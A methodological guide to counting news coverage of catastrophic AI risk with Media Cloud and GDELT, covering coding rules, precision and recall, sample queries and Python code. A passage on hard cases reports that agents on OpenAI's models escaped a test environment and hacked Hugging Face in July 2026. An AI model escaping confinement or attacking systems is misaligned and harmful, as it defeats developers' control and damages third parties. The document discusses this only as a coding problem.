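# Counting news coverage of catastrophic AI risk with Media Cloud, GDELT and press archives

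## What a count of AI-risk news measures

A news-volume series is a count of the news articles that discuss a subject, repeated at a fixed interval, usually a week or a month. Researchers build such series to see when the press started covering a subject, how much coverage it gave and when it moved on. A series for catastrophic AI risk counts articles that raise the possibility of artificial intelligence causing human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or mass deaths. The articles come from an archive, meaning any searchable store of news texts or of records about them. Media Cloud and GDELT are free. Media Cloud is an open database of online news that two American universities run with a non-profit group, and GDELT is a project that extracts data on events from news around the world. Factiva, LexisNexis and ProQuest sell access.

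A series of article counts is mainly useful for checking impressions. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* looked back on the warnings of a few years earlier and concluded, "Collectively, we just stopped talking about the end of the world." Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described the opposite, an online panic over the odds that AI researchers give for human extinction. Each could be right about the time it describes. A series can at least show whether the number of articles fell and when it rose again.

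A count of AI-risk news measures what the press published, not how many people read it or what they believed afterwards. A front-page investigation and a short item that forty people opened each add one to the total. The panic that Axios described began with a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, which drew over 110 million views on X. A news count includes only the articles that outlets ran about the post, not those views. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) also separates coverage from public response, listing intensity of coverage and resonance with the public as two of the conditions under which an issue becomes political. The gap between coverage and public response may be widening. *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that fewer readers now get their news from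 journalism, but still treats online reporting as a good proxy for what circulates on social platforms.

### From article to plotted point

An article passes through several steps before it becomes part of a point on a chart, and each step can introduce a different error. After an outlet publishes the article, an archive has to capture it. Media Cloud's software polls the feeds in which outlets list their new pages, fetches each address, extracts the text and date, and makes the result searchable about a day later. Capture error is whatever the archive loses at this step. Bermejo and colleagues say that nobody can collect everything, because of paywalls, blocks, awkward formats and breakdowns. Some losses are large and sudden. *ReGKG-2025* (2026) reconstructs the period from 14 June to 2 July 2025, which is missing entirely from the Global Knowledge Graph, one of GDELT's main datasets. Anyone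 who plotted that dataset by week without knowing about the gap would see AI coverage apparently stop for nearly three weeks. Gradual losses are harder to spot. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, took in fewer reports in 2022, and its editors attribute the dip to limits in their data collection, not to a real decline in incidents.

Next, the article has to match a query. A Media Cloud query consists of search terms, a date range and a list of outlets, and the system looks for the terms in the full text of stored articles. A query can return irrelevant articles and miss relevant ones. For example, a search for "AI" and "extinction" returns articles about software that tracks endangered frogs, but misses an article warning that machines may "wipe us out".

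A person or a program then reads each hit and accepts or rejects it. Coding errors occur when the reader misapplies the rule or the rule itself is faulty. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to sort harms from AI news into categories. Their published instructions define the category "existential_threats" as unequal access to AI technologies, nearly repeating the definition of a neighbouring category on ethics. The model still did well on existential threats, presumably because it relied on the category's name, though the mistake may be only in the published appendix. Either possibility is a reason to read a classifier's instructions before trusting its counts.

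Media Cloud defines a story as one unique web address, so a news-agency report that forty sites carry counts as forty stories. An analyst can keep all the copies to measure how much text was available, or merge them to better estimate how many times journalists wrote about the subject. Duplication error occurs when that choice doesn't fit the research question, or when a merging program combines separate articles that only look alike.

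Last, the analyst usually divides by a total, the denominator, so that a busy news month is not mistaken for a surge of interest. Media Cloud's search page shows both the raw number of matching stories per day and their percentage of all stories from the same outlets. Denominator error means dividing by the wrong total, or comparing shares of different totals. The same count can give very different percentages, both correct, depending on the total. In the *Global Perspectives* study, Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI. Those 1,180 or so articles make up 2.8% of all 42,853 AI articles whose text the researchers had obtained.

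### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a query or classifier sorts articles. Precision is the share of hits that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant articles that are among the hits. In the *Global Perspectives* study, two authors labelled 1,060 one-sentence summaries of harms by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o's. They report a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.95 for existential risks, based on 38 summaries that belonged in the category. Those figures imply the following counts.

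| | Coders: existential risk | Coders: anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Model: existential risk | 36 true hits | 12 false hits |
| Model: anything else | 2 misses | 1,010 correct rejections |

Precision is 36 / (36 + 12) = 0.75, and recall is 36 / (36 + 2) = 0.95. The model would have counted 48 cases where the coders counted 38, about a quarter too many. Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,060 decisions that were right, is almost 99% despite this overcount. Accuracy is close to useless when the subject is rare, because a model that rejected every summary would still have scored 96%.

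The recall figure also describes only one step of the process. The team had already lost about three quarters of the articles it tried to download, mostly to paywalls and dead links. If GPT-4o overlooked a remark about extinction when it first summarised an article, that remark never reached the test. Recall was also calculated from only 38 cases, so one more miss would have lowered it to 0.92.

When article counts are tracked over time, constant errors matter less than errors that change. If a query always finds 80% of the relevant articles, every count is too low, but the trend keeps its shape and researchers can correct the counts using measured precision and recall. If journalists change their vocabulary and recall drops from 80% to 50%, the counts fall even though the amount of coverage hasn't changed.

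### A coding rule with three levels

Precision and recall have no meaning without a definition of "relevant." The following rule is short enough for a coder to remember.

> An article counts if it raises the possibility that, in the real world, AI could cause (a) human extinction, (b) a permanent loss of human control over AI systems or over society, or (c) a million or more deaths, whether stated or plainly implied by wording such as "the collapse of civilisation". The AI may act by itself or be used by people. The article may assert, report, doubt or mock the possibility, but it must describe the outcome itself, in any words, rather than leave the coder to infer it.

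The threshold of a million is arbitrary, but without a number coders will disagree about articles on chemical weapons. The last sentence is the most important because people who know the field can connect almost any AI story to catastrophe, and a count that relies on those connections measures the coders' thinking rather than the news coverage.

Each accepted article then gets a level:

1. Passing mention: one or two sentences on the risk.
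2. At least a paragraph: three sentences or more, together or scattered. (News paragraphs often run to a single sentence, so counting paragraph breaks does not work.)
3. Mainly about it: the headline or the first 100 words present the risk as the article's subject.

The 100-word limit has a precedent in *MediaGraph* (2026), which used Media Cloud to analyze Indian protest coverage. It kept only the first 100 words of each article, on the ground that news writing puts the essentials first. The limit suits news reports better than magazine features, which may take a page to reach their subject, so the coder has to read further into features.

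The choice of level can change the results considerably. A full-text search counts passing mentions unless someone reads the hits, so it gives the largest count. That count also tends to follow the total volume of AI news, because reporters covering a regulation or a stock-market listing often add a standard sentence about extinction. It can rise for a year even if no editor commissions an article about the risk. Counting only articles mainly about the risk comes closest to recording editors' decisions, but there are few of them, so the weekly counts fluctuate widely. The middle level is the best single choice for most purposes, though recording all three takes almost no extra work once the coder has read the article.

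The 7.24% in the *Global Perspectives* study is in effect the share of articles that mention an existential harm at all, even in passing. Allaham and colleagues told the model to list every harm in an article, and they counted the article if any of those harms was existential. Existential harms made up 3.5% of all the harms listed.

### Hard cases

An article on AI and job losses that quotes one sentence about extinction is a passing mention, so it belongs in the widest count and in neither of the others. The Axios article on the extinction debate is mainly about the risk and mentions jobs and power bills only in its closing lines. A count of coverage of AI and employment would have to include that article if it included passing mentions.

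The phrase "in the real world" determines whether a film review counts. The coder rejects a review that only recounts a plot in which machines exterminate humanity. If the reviewer adds that some of the people building AI fear something similar, the coder includes the article and assigns it the level that remark warrants. Keyword queries are bad at separating the two kinds of review because they share nearly all their vocabulary.

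A column that ridicules extinction fears from beginning to end still counts as mainly about catastrophic AI risk, because the series measures attention, not agreement. Many articles contain both alarm and skepticism. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives estimates of 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive alongside AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." Measuring whether coverage has grown more alarmed requires a second code for each article's stance.

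Autonomous weapons are the hardest subject to classify. Reports on drones that choose their own targets are about AI that kills, but most concern deaths on the scale of a battlefield, so the rule excludes them. It includes reports that raise the possibility of mass killing by swarms or of an AI system setting off a nuclear exchange. Published schemes classify these risks differently. The taxonomy in *Informing AI Risk Assessment* puts autonomous weapons under malicious use, together with cyberattacks, while the *Global Perspectives* study gives war and the use of nuclear weapons, following a loss of control over AI, as examples of existential risk.

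In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models slipped out of their developer's control, escaping a test environment and hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Cameron (2026) wrote in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that the agent "ran amok" and freed itself from confinement, but her report doesn't mention extinction, catastrophe or a lasting loss of control. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, published the same day, Stokel-Walker (2026) quoted experts who disagreed over whether "rogue" was the right word, and one who called the event an inflection point in AI safety. In September, Sabin (2026) wrote in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that AI labs could no longer guarantee that their agents would not swarm and escape.

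The rule excludes Cameron's article because it describes a temporary escape and does not link it to a permanent loss of control. It also excludes Stokel-Walker's, though that is a closer call, and two careful coders could disagree about Sabin's. But it would be unreasonable for a series on AI risk to show nothing in the week of the break-in. The remedy is a separate mark, "control incident", for any article about a real AI system acting outside its developer's control. The analyst can plot those articles as a second line, or add them to the first and say so. Loosening the main rule to include them would also let in every article about a chatbot that ignored an instruction.

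### Narrow and broad definitions

Some researchers would narrow the rule to extinction and takeover by AI, which would give the series one clear meaning. They could use it to check whether the press stopped talking about the AI apocalypse. The comparison could cover many years, because the idea of machines ending humanity changes less than the list of harms AI can cause. But the count would be small, and some of the exclusions would be odd. An article on an AI-designed pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity would not qualify. Journalists don't keep to the narrow sense either. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society.

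The broad alternative includes any severe harm. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor records events in which AI causes, or could plausibly cause, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The break-in at Hugging Face would count under this definition. Each event is a cluster of articles about one happening, so the monitor's totals are not comparable with counts of articles. A monitor of this kind can show how the mix of reported harms shifts. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks 14 themes for that purpose, including child safety, privacy and synthetic media.

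A broad series cannot stand in for a narrow one. TIME reported that incidents of malicious actors using AI, particularly for scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. Coverage of those incidents alone would make a broad series rise steeply, even if coverage of catastrophe did not increase. The two studies by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos allow a rough measure of the difference, since both used GDELT for January 2022 to October 2024, with nearly the same search terms and the same list of approved outlets. In one study, existential risks appeared in 6.7% of the North American articles that reported harms. In the other, the broader category "AI system safety, failures, & limitations" appeared in 20% of the American ones. That category includes both human extinction and software that works badly. Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning outlets in it wrote about matters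 such as ChatGPT's weak guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote about the annihilation of humankind.

The three-part rule above falls between the two, nearer the narrow end. Coding its parts separately, with one mark each for extinction, loss of control and mass death, works best because an analyst can combine narrow categories later but would have to reread all the articles to split a broad one.

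## Building a series with Media Cloud

Media Cloud is the easiest place to start a series because it is free, searches the full text of articles and supplies a denominator with every count. The project began at Harvard in 2007 to study how blogs influenced the mainstream press. The first full description of the system, *Media Cloud* by Roberts, Bhargava and colleagues (2021), reported that it was taking in roughly a million articles a day from about 60,000 outlets. The team has since rewritten the software and dropped many of the blogs. Bermejo and colleagues describe the new system, which held over 1.8 billion articles in December 2025 and was adding almost 400,000 a day. Volume has declined since 2022, and the team is not sure why.

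### From the outlet directory to the index

Media Cloud starts its collection from a directory of news sites that people maintain by hand. In December 2025 the directory listed 1,147,442 outlets, but only about 26,000 were live, meaning they regularly supplied new articles. About 95% of the entries have fewer than 100 articles. Most of those are left over from a discontinued tool that followed links between articles and added a placeholder for every new site it reached. A listing is therefore no evidence that Media Cloud collects an outlet's articles. Media Cloud's *Media Source Guide* describes two fields that are better evidence: the date of the first article collected and the average number of articles per week.

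For each outlet, the software looks for feeds. An RSS feed is a machine-readable list of a site's latest articles, and a Google News sitemap is a similar list that publishers prepare for Google. The program that checks the feeds adjusts its timing so that between 33% and 66% of the addresses in a feed are new at each visit. If a feed lists the latest 30 articles, the program tries to return after every 10 to 20 new ones. This overlap makes it less likely that an article will drop off the bottom of the feed between two visits. A sudden burst of publishing could still push articles off before the program returns, and bursts tend to come on the days that matter most for a series.

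Media Cloud mostly can't collect stories from an outlet that has no RSS feed. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why Economists and Doctors Are Monitoring Local News* (2025) notes that local outlets in particular often lack one. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, was building a tool to cover such outlets by having language models write a scraper for each site. Media Cloud added sitemaps as a source partly because RSS is in decline.

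A second program fetches each address. If a page fails to load, the program tries again an hour later, and it gives up after too many failures. It tries to identify itself to every site as an academic project, which is courteous but makes it easy to block. Columbia Journalism Review reports that publishers are restricting access to their content, largely to keep AI companies from training on it, and that researchers may lose access as a side effect.

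Paywalled sites sometimes supply only titles and summaries. In 2021, for example, Media Cloud could index only the first paragraph of Wall Street Journal articles. The missing text affects the three levels of the coding rule unequally. An article mainly about extinction will probably say so in its title or opening, so a search can still find it, but the search will miss a passing mention twenty paragraphs down. If an outlet tightens its paywall halfway through the period, the series will lose that outlet's passing mentions from then on but keep most of its articles mainly about extinction.

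The software then separates the article from the rest of the page and identifies its title, language and publication date. The date doesn't include a time, because few pages give one and the time zone is often unclear. An article published late in the evening can therefore be counted under the neighbouring day. This can cause errors in a daily series but rarely affects a weekly one.

Each record also has an "indexed date", the date Media Cloud processed the article. In Media Cloud's published sample record, the article is from September 2023 and the indexed date is in February 2024. Articles can therefore be added to a week after an analyst has counted it, so it is worth recording the date of every download and rerunning the older weeks before publishing.

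Finally, the record goes into the index, which runs on the open-source search engine Elasticsearch. Counts from the old system, which the team switched off in December 2023, may not match counts from this index for the same weeks. One reason is that the old system, as Roberts and colleagues describe it, deleted any sentence that an outlet repeated on the same day, which would have removed some of the stock sentences about extinction that reporters reuse. To continue a published series, it is better to rerun it from the beginning than to add new weeks to the old counts.

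### A sample query

Most users search a collection, a ready-made list of outlets, and for American coverage the obvious one is the US national collection, number 34412234. A query is easy to write when the subject has a name of its own. For Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, the Tow Center used Media Cloud to chart online coverage of the chatbot, and found that it only really picked up in January and February 2023, about two months after the launch. Hardly any article about ChatGPT avoids the word "ChatGPT". Catastrophic risk has no such label, so the query has to list several ways of describing it:

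```
language:en
AND (AI OR "artificial intelligence" OR superintelligen*)
AND (
     "human extinction" OR "extinction of humanity"
  OR "wipe out humanity" OR "existential risk"
  OR "AI extinction"~15
  OR "AI takeover" OR "lose control AI"~10 OR "loss control AI"~10
  OR "AI kill millions"~10 OR "AI kill billions"~10
  OR "collapse of civilization"
)
```

The first line restricts the hits to English. The second requires a mention of AI, and the asterisk lets one term match both "superintelligence" and "superintelligent". The long bracket follows the three parts of the coding rule: extinction, then loss of control, then mass death.

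According to Media Cloud's *Advanced Search Query Guide*, quotation marks alone require an exact phrase, while adding a tilde and a number after them requires the words to be within that distance of each other. "AI extinction"~15 therefore finds an article in which "extinction" appears a dozen words after "AI". AND and OR must be in capitals. Words with no operator between them are treated as joined by AND, so *existential risk* without quotation marks would match any article containing both words, even if they appear in unrelated passages. The system doesn't support regular expressions, which programmers use to search for patterns in text.

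These terms are a first draft. "AI takeover" will catch companies buying AI start-ups, and "existential risk" will catch publishers worrying about their own survival. It is tempting to remove such hits with NOT, but NOT drops every article that contains the unwanted word, including relevant ones. A stricter variant searches headlines only:

```
language:en AND article_title:AI AND article_title:extinction
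```

This finds some of the articles mainly about the risk and very few passing mentions. It also misses every headline containing "doom" or "apocalypse".

### Running it on the web page

Users need only a free account to search on the web page. They open the advanced search, paste in the query, pick the collection and set the dates. Media Cloud's *Search Tool Guide* warns that users who switch to the advanced search cannot move their query back to the simple one. The results appear in several panels.

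| Panel | What it contains | Use in an AI-risk series |
|---|---|---|
| Total attention | Hits in the whole period, and their percentage of all articles from the chosen outlets | Shows at once if the query is far too broad or too narrow |
| Attention over time | The same two figures for each day | The series itself |
| Sample results | A small selection of hits | A quick look for stray subjects |
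| Words (experimental) | The most frequent words in the results | Words like "species" or "acquisition" point to false hits |
| Languages | The most common languages among the hits | Should be English only, given the first line of the query |
| Sources | The outlets with the most hits | Shows whether a few outlets account for most of the line |

The data for the series can be downloaded from the "attention over time" panel as a CSV file, which opens in any spreadsheet. The percentage for a week is the week's total hits divided by the total number of articles published that week. Averaging the daily percentages is worse because it gives a quiet Sunday as much weight as a busy Wednesday. Suppose the outlets publish 20,000 articles on Wednesday, of which 40 are hits (0.2%), and 5,000 on Sunday, of which 30 are hits (0.6%). The average of the two percentages is 0.4%, but hits make up only 0.28%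 of the 25,000 articles.

The language filter is part of the query, so it limits the hits but not the total, which includes everything the chosen outlets published in any language. If a collection gains several Spanish-language outlets, the percentage falls even if English-language coverage stays the same.

Media Cloud's terms of use allow anyone to republish the resulting counts and charts. Crediting the project is recommended but not required. Anyone who publishes the results should also keep the list of outlets used, since Media Cloud regularly updates its collections. Media Cloud's *Batch Updating Collections* mentions a "Download Source CSV" button on each collection's page, which saves the current list.

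### Running it from Python

For a series that needs regular updating, a short program is more convenient than the web page. After installing the client with `pip install mediacloud` and obtaining a key from the account page, an analyst could run the following:

```python
import datetime as dt
import time
import mediacloud.api

US_NATIONAL = 34412234
search = mediacloud.api.SearchApi("YOUR_API_KEY")
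query = """..."""                      # the full query goes here

rows = []
start = dt.date(2026, 1, 5)            # a Monday
while start < dt.date(2026, 11, 30):
    end = start + dt.timedelta(days=6)
    r = search.story_count(query=query, start_date=start,
                           end_date=end, collection_ids=[US_NATIONAL])
    rows.append((start, r["relevant"], r["total"]))
    start += dt.timedelta(days=7)
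    time.sleep(30)                     # stay under the rate limit
```

Each row contains the first day of a week and that week's number of hits and total number of articles from the collection. Dividing the hits by the total gives the share of articles that match the query. The name "relevant" means only that an article matched the query, not that anyone has judged it relevant.

The half-minute pause is needed because Media Cloud limits some kinds of request to two a minute. With the pause, the 47 weeks in the example take about 24 minutes. Our World in Data's *Media Deaths Analysis*, a published notebook that compares what Americans die from with what the news covers, uses the same pause and is a good model.

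They use little of the weekly quota, which Media Cloud sets at 4,000 requests by default. Media Cloud says this is enough for roughly 300 searches on the web page, or for paging through about 4 million articles. A web search therefore uses around 13 requests, even if the researcher needs only one number, presumably because it fills all the panels at once. Researchers can ask for a higher limit, and Bermejo and colleagues say the team regularly raises it for people who describe their project.

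Media Cloud's documentation is uneven, and the outdated parts can waste a newcomer's time. Its *Search APIs* page still advertises "200 million+ stories", about a ninth of the December 2025 total. The 2021 paper describes two research tools, Explorer and Topic Mapper, that the current search page has replaced. Bhargava's *API Tutorial Notebooks* (2020) offer worked lessons in measuring coverage, but the last update in their change list is from December 2023 and matches version 4.1.0 of the client, which has since reached 4.5.0. The client's own page includes an example headed "Count Stories Matching a Query" that does not use the counting function. It downloads the list of matching articles page by page and then counts them, which takes many more requests when the list is long.

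### Checking hits without the text

Media Cloud searches the full text of articles but does not provide it, for copyright reasons. A download of the matches lists each article's title, outlet, date, language and URL, so somebody has to open the page to see whether the article is relevant. The analyst retrieves the URLs with the Python client's `story_list` function, draws a random sample, fetches those pages and applies the coding rule. The "sample results" panel cannot replace this random sample, because Media Cloud does not describe its selection as random.

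Researchers should fetch articles soon after publication, before links die. A sample that shrinks as much as Allaham and colleagues' did may no longer resemble the hits it came from. Paywalled outlets drop out first, including several of the papers that cover AI most closely. A library subscription helps a human coder read paywalled articles more than it helps a program fetch them.

Skipping this check is risky because the ratio of passing mentions to articles about a subject varies a good deal. Our World in Data kept two counts for each cause of death, a stricter one and one labelled "single mentions". For the New York Times in 2023, respiratory disease had 212 articles on the stricter count and 392 on the looser one, not quite double. Stroke had 119 and 789, more than six times as many. Some of that gap is probably due to the word's use in swimming and golf. No single correction factor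 would work for both causes, and there is no reason to expect one to work for AI risk in every year.

### Sections, aggregators and languages

Since the rebuild, Media Cloud has treated each web domain as one outlet, with a few exceptions. The old system let several entries share a domain, so a researcher could follow the New York Times's opinion pages separately from its news. Researchers can still do this by searching on the article's URL. It would be useful for AI risk, where a rise in columns about extinction means something different from a rise in reporting.

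One way to single out opinion articles is to create a "child" outlet with an address pattern, which must start with the domain and matches every address that begins the same way. This suits the Guardian, whose opinion articles all have "commentisfree" straight after the domain. It doesn't suit the New York Times, which puts the date before the section name. For the Times, the analyst can add a condition such as `url:*opinion*` to the query, but this will also match a news report with "public-opinion-poll" in its address. Media Cloud asks people to use address patterns sparingly because they slow queries considerably.

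Downloading the list of hits and sorting the URLs on one's own computer gives the number of opinion pieces about AI risk without a slow search. Calculating their share of all opinion pieces still requires one, because the denominator is no longer every story in the newspaper.

Google, Yahoo, the Japanese portal goo and Blogdomago contribute a disproportionate number of articles to the index. These four large aggregators republish or link to other sites' news. The curated collections exclude them, and users have to choose the outlets for every search, so the aggregators enter a count only if the user selects them. But the index's total of 1.8 billion and the figure of 400,000 articles a day both include them, so an analyst who divides a collection's hits by either number is also counting aggregator articles in the denominator.

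Media Cloud's index contains articles in over 100 languages, about 44% of them in English, but it does not support searching in logographic languages, whose characters stand for words or parts of words. Bermejo and colleagues put Japanese at 4.2% of the index and Chinese at 3.2%, together more than 130 million articles that a query in Japanese or Chinese cannot reliably find. If a translated version of the sample query returned almost nothing from a Chinese collection, that would not be evidence that the Chinese press ignores the risk. China's English-language newspapers are searchable, but they are written largely for readers abroad.

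Media Cloud's national collections are better for comparing other countries than a filter on the country field. Only 41% of live outlets have a country recorded, so the filter would silently drop the other 59%. People assembled the collections country by country, putting over 28,000 outlets in more than 1,500 national and provincial lists. Their quality varies with how recently somebody used them for research. Combining all the collections does not give a representative sample of the world's press. Roberts and colleagues say the database as a whole is not a useful representative sample, and only reflects the outlets and topics the project has been interested in.

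## Building a series with GDELT

GDELT updates every few minutes and, unlike Media Cloud, can search Chinese and Japanese news. Counting articles with it is harder, though, because GDELT is several datasets and only some have one record per article. None includes the article's text, so someone has to open the links to check the hits.

| Dataset | What one record describes | Starts | Use in an AI-risk series |
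|---|---|---|---|
| DOC 2.0 article search | An article | January 2017 for timelines | The series itself |
| Global Knowledge Graph | An article's themes, names and tone | February 2015 (current version) | Finding candidate articles |
| Web NGrams | Words or short phrases in an article | January 2020 | Counting phrases without the search interface |
| Television data | A short clip or a single mention | July 2009 | A separate line |
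| Event table | An action, such as a protest or a threat | 1979 | None |

Most of these start dates come from *Data Sources & Access Matrix*, a guide to a Python library for GDELT. The date for DOC 2.0 is disputed.

### Why event counts are not article counts

The event table is the best-known part of GDELT. Software scans each article for actions, gives every action a code from a scheme called CAMEO, and records who did it, to whom and where. Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, used the table to list protests in six European countries. They began with 379,747 events. Each row gave the number of articles about an event but linked to only one, so the team had to search a second table, of mentions, for more than 982,000 further links.

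CAMEO comes from the study of war and diplomacy and has codes for hunger strikes, blockades and riots. An opinion piece arguing that AI could end humanity describes no action by one party against another. It will probably produce no row, or a row for "make statement", a code that covers almost anything a public figure says. The mentions table doesn't solve this, because it lists only articles in which the software found an event.

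Articles that do produce rows often produce several. GDELT Cloud, a commercial service that sells its own coding of the same news, matched 104 articles from one week of Nigerian coverage to 408 rows in the event table. One article reported that Nigerian and American forces had killed 20 Islamic State fighters, but the row GDELT Cloud shows beside it records an unspecified statement by "Africa", located in Iraq. GDELT Cloud benefits if the free product looks bad, but academic work also finds a high error rate. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Wang and others in which only 21% of the working, non-duplicate links that GDELT had coded as protests were about an actual protest.

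### A count through DOC 2.0

DOC 2.0 searches the full text of articles and is the closest equivalent to Media Cloud's search page. A request is a set of parameters, which a short program can send:

```
query         = ("artificial intelligence" OR superintelligence)
                ("human extinction" OR "existential risk" OR
                 "wipe out humanity" OR "collapse of civilization")
                sourcelang:english
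mode          = timelinevolraw
format        = csv
startdatetime = 20260105000000
enddatetime   = 20261129235959
```

An article has to match at least one term in each bracket. The query omits "AI" because search systems often reject or ignore two-letter words, so the term is worth testing separately before adding it. The query is also simpler than the Media Cloud one because, according to the GDELT Project's manual, brackets cannot be nested and the proximity operator, as in `near15:"machines extinction"`, takes single words but not phrases.

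Another operator, `repeat3:"extinction"`, keeps only articles that use the word at least three times. This removes many passing mentions without anyone reading them, but it still keeps long articles about the extinction of frog species and drops columns about AI wiping out humanity that use the word only once or twice.

In `timelinevolraw` mode, the interface returns the number of matching articles in each interval and the number of all articles GDELT monitored in that interval, which it calls "norm". `timelinevol` returns only the first number divided by the second, as a percentage. The raw mode is better because the analyst cannot recover the counts from the percentage. For periods longer than a week the interval is a day, so the analyst adds up the matching articles and the norms for each week before dividing, as with Media Cloud.

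Like Media Cloud's language filter, a country or language filter in DOC 2.0 limits the hits but not the total, which in GDELT covers everything it monitors worldwide. A second raw request with only the country and language filters should return a total for the matching outlets, which is a much better denominator.

The interface can also smooth a timeline with a moving average over up to 30 intervals. This is best left off because the average includes earlier intervals, which makes peaks appear later, by up to several weeks at the strongest setting. A spike in coverage could then appear to follow an event that it actually preceded.

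### Drawing a sample from a list of 250

The analyst needs links to check the hits, and a different mode, `artlist`, provides them. It returns 75 articles by default and 250 at most. Timelines have no such limit, so a timeline can show 900 hits on a day for which `artlist` returns only 250.

For anything published since 16 September 2018, the default order combines how well the text matches with how popular the outlet is. Those 250 articles therefore favour close matches from well-known publications, and precision measured on them will probably be too high. To avoid this, researchers can request the list in time slices short enough to return fewer than 250 articles each, join the slices, and draw the sample from the combined list. The shortest slice allowed is 15 minutes, which should be short enough on all but the most extraordinary days.

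### Searching in translation

GDELT machine-translates articles into English and searches the translations. When DOC 2.0 launched, its translation covered 65 languages, which made up 98.4% of GDELT's non-English volume. One English query can therefore find articles from Tokyo, Cairo and São Paulo, which helps when comparing countries.

But the query searches the translated text, so its results depend on the translation software's wording. A German article on the "Auslöschung der Menschheit" might come out as "extinction of humanity", "annihilation of mankind" or "obliteration of the human race", and the sample query would miss all three. Recall will differ between languages for reasons unrelated to press coverage. It could also change suddenly within one language if GDELT changed its translation software. Before comparing countries, an analyst should collect a few dozen relevant articles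 in each language by other means and check how many the query finds. Without that check, limiting the query to `sourcelang:english` is safer.

### How far back the search goes

The GDELT Project's own pages give conflicting accounts of how far back a search can go. The manual describes a rolling window of three months and then, under the next heading, a search back to January 2017. Two posts from 2018 explain most of the contradiction. Early that year, the GDELT Project extended the search to a full year but kept three months as the default. A few months later, it announced in *DOC 2.0 Updates* that a fixed start date of 1 January 2017 had permanently replaced the rolling window. The same update restricted every mode except timelines to the last three months of whatever period the user requests.

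Third parties still describe a shorter window. *Data Sources & Access Matrix* lists a rolling three months, and the documentation for GdeltForge, a program for downloading GDELT's archive, mentions "up to 250 articles from the last three months". Both descriptions fit the default setting but not the 2018 rule for timelines, and the GDELT Project is the better authority on its own product. Most likely, timelines reach back to January 2017, and article lists are available for older periods if the user requests at most three months at a time.

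The setting is disputed and may have changed over eight years, so it is worth testing. A raw timeline for an ordinary word such as "government" in February 2017 would show whether GDELT returns counts for that month.

A more pressing problem in 2026 is that requests to GDELT can fail. The GDELT Project's *Scaling GDELT For A New Era* explains that the search system had reached its limits and was turning away requests at busy times. The project planned to move everything to Spanner, a large Google database, starting with television and ending with the interfaces that programs use. A program that collects a series should retry failed requests and, if they keep failing, record a gap rather than a zero, which would look like a drop in coverage on a chart.

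### Counting from the word files

While the move was under way, the GDELT Project published *Using The New Web NGrams Dataset To Find Relevant Coverage*, which asked researchers to search a new set of files instead of using the search interfaces where they could. Each pair of files covers one minute of news. The first file lists every four-word phrase in every article, with an article number and a count, and the second gives each article's title, language and web address.

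An analyst can count the articles in one file that contain "human extinction" with a single command:

```
grep -i $'\thuman extinction' ngrams.txt | cut -f1 | sort -u | wc -l
```

The first search finds four-word phrases that begin with the two-word search term. The analyst keeps their article numbers, removes duplicates and counts the rest. To also require a mention of AI, the analyst runs a second search for "artificial intelligence" and keeps only the article numbers found by both searches. The numbering restarts in every file, so the analyst has to store each number with its file name. The second file of each pair lists the articles, so it should also supply a denominator.

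This method is slower but more transparent. The analyst can see which words matched, calculate totals for any group of outlets, and rerun the count later on the same files. The drawbacks are the volume, up to 10,080 pairs of files a week, and the four-word limit, which rules out searching for "AI" within 15 words of "extinction". The notice doesn't mention translation, so it is safest to assume that English phrases find only English articles. An older set, Web NGrams 3.0, covers earlier years, starting in January 2020.

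### Themes and television

The Global Knowledge Graph adds a batch of records every 15 minutes, each listing the people, organisations, places and themes in an article. It has no searchable text. Each theme is a single label for a list of phrases, which can run to hundreds or even thousands, according to the manual. Themes are therefore convenient for large, settled subjects such as terrorism, but for catastrophic AI risk they are useful mainly for reducing the number of articles to check. The analyst selects articles whose themes, names or web addresses suggest AI, then fetches the pages and applies the coding rule.

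The full table takes up about 3.6 terabytes on BigQuery, Google's paid database service. *Data Sources & Access Matrix* estimates that scanning it all costs about $18, and warns that a query limited to 100 rows can still scan the whole table. A version divided by date lets the analyst pay only for the days needed. The dataset also has a gap of almost three weeks in June 2025, so its weekly totals need checking before use.

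GDELT's television data use different units from its article data. The earlier version of its Television Explorer reported totals in 15-second clips for each station. For the new version, the GDELT Project's *Search At Spanner Scale* describes timelines that count every time a phrase is spoken or appears on screen, across more than seven million hours of broadcasts. A guest who says "extinction" five times in one interview adds five to the total, while an article that uses the word five times adds one to a DOC 2.0 timeline. Television can be a second line on the chart, but its counts can't be meaningfully added to article counts.

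### GDELT Cloud is a different product

A search for GDELT in 2026 also turns up GDELT Cloud, which offers cleaner data, better documentation and paid plans. Despite its name, it looks like an independent business that builds on GDELT's public feed of article links. Its data catalogue calls the GDELT Project an "upstream provider" and states that GDELT Cloud uses none of the project's derived products. GDELT Cloud's *Terms of Service* (2026) give an email address but name no company or person behind the service, and they neither claim nor deny a formal connection to the GDELT Project.

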